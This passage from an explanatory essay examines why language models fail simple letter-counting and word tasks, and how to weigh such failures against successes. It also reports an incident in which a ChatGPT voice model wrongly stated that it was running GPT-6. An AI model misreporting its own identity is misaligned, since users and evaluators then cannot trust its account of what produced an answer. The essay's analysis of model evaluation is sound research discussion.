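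One objection is that these allowances could excuse any failure. In a comment on Language Log's *AI systems still can't count* (2025), Jonathan Smith complained that "for literally ANY wrong answer" the explanation is "well tokenization". If defenders attribute every success to competence but every failure to the test conditions, no test could show that a model lacks an ability.

An excuse for failure can still be testable, as some invented figures show. Suppose a system that can count fails 40% of questions about ordinary words because tokens hide the letters, while one that can't count fails 80%. A failure is then only twice as likely from the second system, so it is weak evidence of inability. If researchers separate the letters and the first system's failure rate falls to 4% while the second's stays at 80%, a failure is 20 times as likely from the system that can't count, which makes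 it much stronger evidence. But if defenders say that a system that can count could fail 80% of the time under any conditions, a failure is equally likely from either system and is not evidence of inability.

To excuse a failure legitimately, researchers have to name a specific obstacle and predict that performance will improve without it. Tokenization meets this standard for letter insertion, because models that read bytes instead of tokens can do the task. It doesn't for counting rows of a's, where the number of tokens per item explained almost none of the variation in how far a model could count. Researchers who find no improvement can still propose another obstacle, but each failed attempt should make them less confident that the model has the ability.

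### Uneven ability

Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute, writes in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026) that people who are good at one task are often good at similar ones, but that AI systems don't follow this pattern. The title is a common term for AI that excels at some problems and fails at others that seem similar.

One of Mitchell's examples is a word problem from a study by Apple researchers. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the size of the kiwis doesn't affect the count. The models the researchers tested in 2025 did substantially worse when problems contained such irrelevant details. The tokenizer didn't hide anything important in these questions, and the extra clause didn't change the arithmetic.

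Kenny Easwaran, replying to Smith on Language Log, compared human and machine intelligence to that of cats and squid. A cat may be frightened by a cucumber, but this doesn't make it bad at catching mice. He argued that each kind of mind makes mistakes that look silly to the others, so a silly mistake is a poor reason to expect failure at a different job.

Sometimes the same task is hard for both people and models. The task in Liberman's 2025 post was to write a paragraph in which the second letters of the sentences spell "CODE". Sentences beginning with "Scouts", "Forests", "Edges" and "Leaves" would work. DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o1 started the sentences with those four letters instead of putting them second, while the more expensive o1 pro succeeded after more than four minutes. A commenter noted that people also find it much harder to list words by their second letter than by their first.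 In McCoy and colleagues' tests, however, a preview version of o1 formed acronyms from second letters almost perfectly. Success with second letters in one task evidently didn't guarantee success in another.

Dai and Fan found that models that could count further also tended to complete longer tasks, so Mitchell's contrast with people is too strong if it means that one AI skill never predicts another. But the correlation is across models, and a model can rank high on both measures and still do surprisingly badly on some easy task.

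The main weakness of this position is that "jagged" describes the pattern without explaining it. If nobody can say where the gaps will be, the term fits any mixture of successes and failures. Gowers tries to be more specific about mathematics. After OpenAI's ten results, Gowers argued that models can't yet be better than people at every aspect of mathematics because, given their speed, they would then have produced a flood of discoveries. Gowers rejects the explanation that they are mainly good at finding counterexamples, since they can also prove difficult statements. Gowers doesn't claim to have a good classification of their abilities, and expects any account of them to become outdated quickly.

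In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) looks for the cause in training. Bhatia trains a language model from scratch on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. The model's vocabulary has 17 symbols, for the tiles, the blank space and the end of the game. It learns by predicting the next symbol in records of solved puzzles. This gives it practice at continuing solutions like those in the records, but not at every position a player might face.

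Letter tasks show in more detail where models fail, because factors such as repeated letters, long tokens and improbable answers predict errors better than how hard a task is for people. None of these factors predicts errors precisely.

### The e's in "seventeen"

On 13 September 2026, a content creator known as Husk posted a conversation with ChatGPT's voice mode about how many e's are in "seventeen". The word has four, but ChatGPT answered three. Landymore reports that it spelled the word correctly, "S-e-v-e-n-t-e-e-n", and then said it had three e's. It kept this answer after Husk pointed out the mistake about five times. It also said it was running GPT-6, but an OpenAI employee said that it was using an older model, GPT-Live-1, and hadn't passed the question on.

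The model spelled the word correctly, so the cause probably wasn't a complete lack of spelling information. It may have miscounted, or it may have repeated its earlier answer, since an early "three" in the conversation can make another "three" more likely. It may also have counted the double e as one letter, so that e, e and ee made three, just as counting the double r in "strawberry" as one letter gives two r's.

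The double-letter explanation doesn't fit an earlier conversation. Dellinger (2026), in *OpenAI Just Can't Beat This TikToker*, reports that Husk asked GPT-Live-1 the same question on its release day in July, and it answered "two". A researcher could test the explanation with "eleven", which has three separate e's, and "nineteen", which has three including a double. If the model merges double letters, it should count three e's in "eleven" and two in "nineteen".

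A viral video also doesn't show how often the model fails. If a model is right 99% of the time and a thousand people try to trick it, about ten will succeed, and those are the conversations people share. Dellinger reports that another user got a wrong answer from GPT-Live-1 for "strawberry", so Husk's question wasn't the only one it got wrong, but two or three examples aren't enough to estimate an error rate.

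The exchange is more informative about ChatGPT as a product. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the voice model handles the conversation itself and delegates to another model, GPT-5.5 at launch, when a question needs web search, deeper reasoning or more complex work. Counting the e's in a word doesn't sound like any of these. If the voice model rates difficulty roughly as a person would, it won't delegate questions that are easy for people but hard for it. Husk asked why repeated objections didn't make the model delegate, and the OpenAI employee called this a "good point".

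The arrangement also affects how to read OpenAI's test results. The company reports that GPT-Live-1 did substantially better than the previous voice mode on the science questions in GPQA, but according to its evaluation notes, GPT-Live-1 used GPT-5.5 in the background. The score therefore describes the two models working together, while Husk spoke to the voice model alone. The pairing can also differ in other products, since GPT-Live-1 can delegate to whatever models and tools it is paired with (OpenAI, *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026).

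The exchange isn't evidence either way about whether GPT-6 can count the e's in "seventeen", because GPT-6 never received the question. In 2025, when people blamed GPT-5's faulty images on an older image model, Marcus dismissed this similar defence because OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as a single system that could handle images too. This is a fair criticism of how a company describes its product. But a researcher estimating what the newest model can do has to know which model inside ChatGPT gave the wrong answer, even if a user has little reason to care.

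### The cost of drawing the wrong conclusion

Someone who mistakes failure on one of these tests for a general inability may reject a tool that would do their job well. Easwaran cites the Pew Research Center, which used language models to find the names of hosts and guests in descriptions of tens of thousands of podcasts. Asking the models to count the r's in "strawberry" would have been a poor way to decide whether they could do this. A researcher can instead check their accuracy by comparing a sample of the extracted names with the podcast descriptions.

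The same mistake leads people to underestimate what AI will soon be able to do. At a dinner the evening before Alpöge's announcement, someone asked Aaronson how long AI would take to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and suggested it would need several more years. Aaronson advised against being sure.

The opposite mistake is to treat a success as proof of reliability. In December 2024, ChatGPT was answering one version of the strawberry question correctly, but a commenter on Liberman's post found that a shorter version, "How many Rs are in strawberry?", still produced "two". Mitchell describes a more serious case from medicine, a network that classified images of skin lesions very accurately. Photographs of malignant lesions often included a ruler, and the network had learned to treat the ruler as a sign of cancer. Its accuracy on those images did not show that it would work in a clinic that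 photographed lesions differently.

More testing helps only if the questions resemble the real work and the researcher uses the same product and settings as that work. Even then, a short run of successes can't rule out a substantial error rate. A model that gets 30 out of 30 questions right could still have a true error rate of almost 10%, because a model with that error rate would get a perfect score about 5% of the time. Ruling out an error rate of 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 correct answers in a row.
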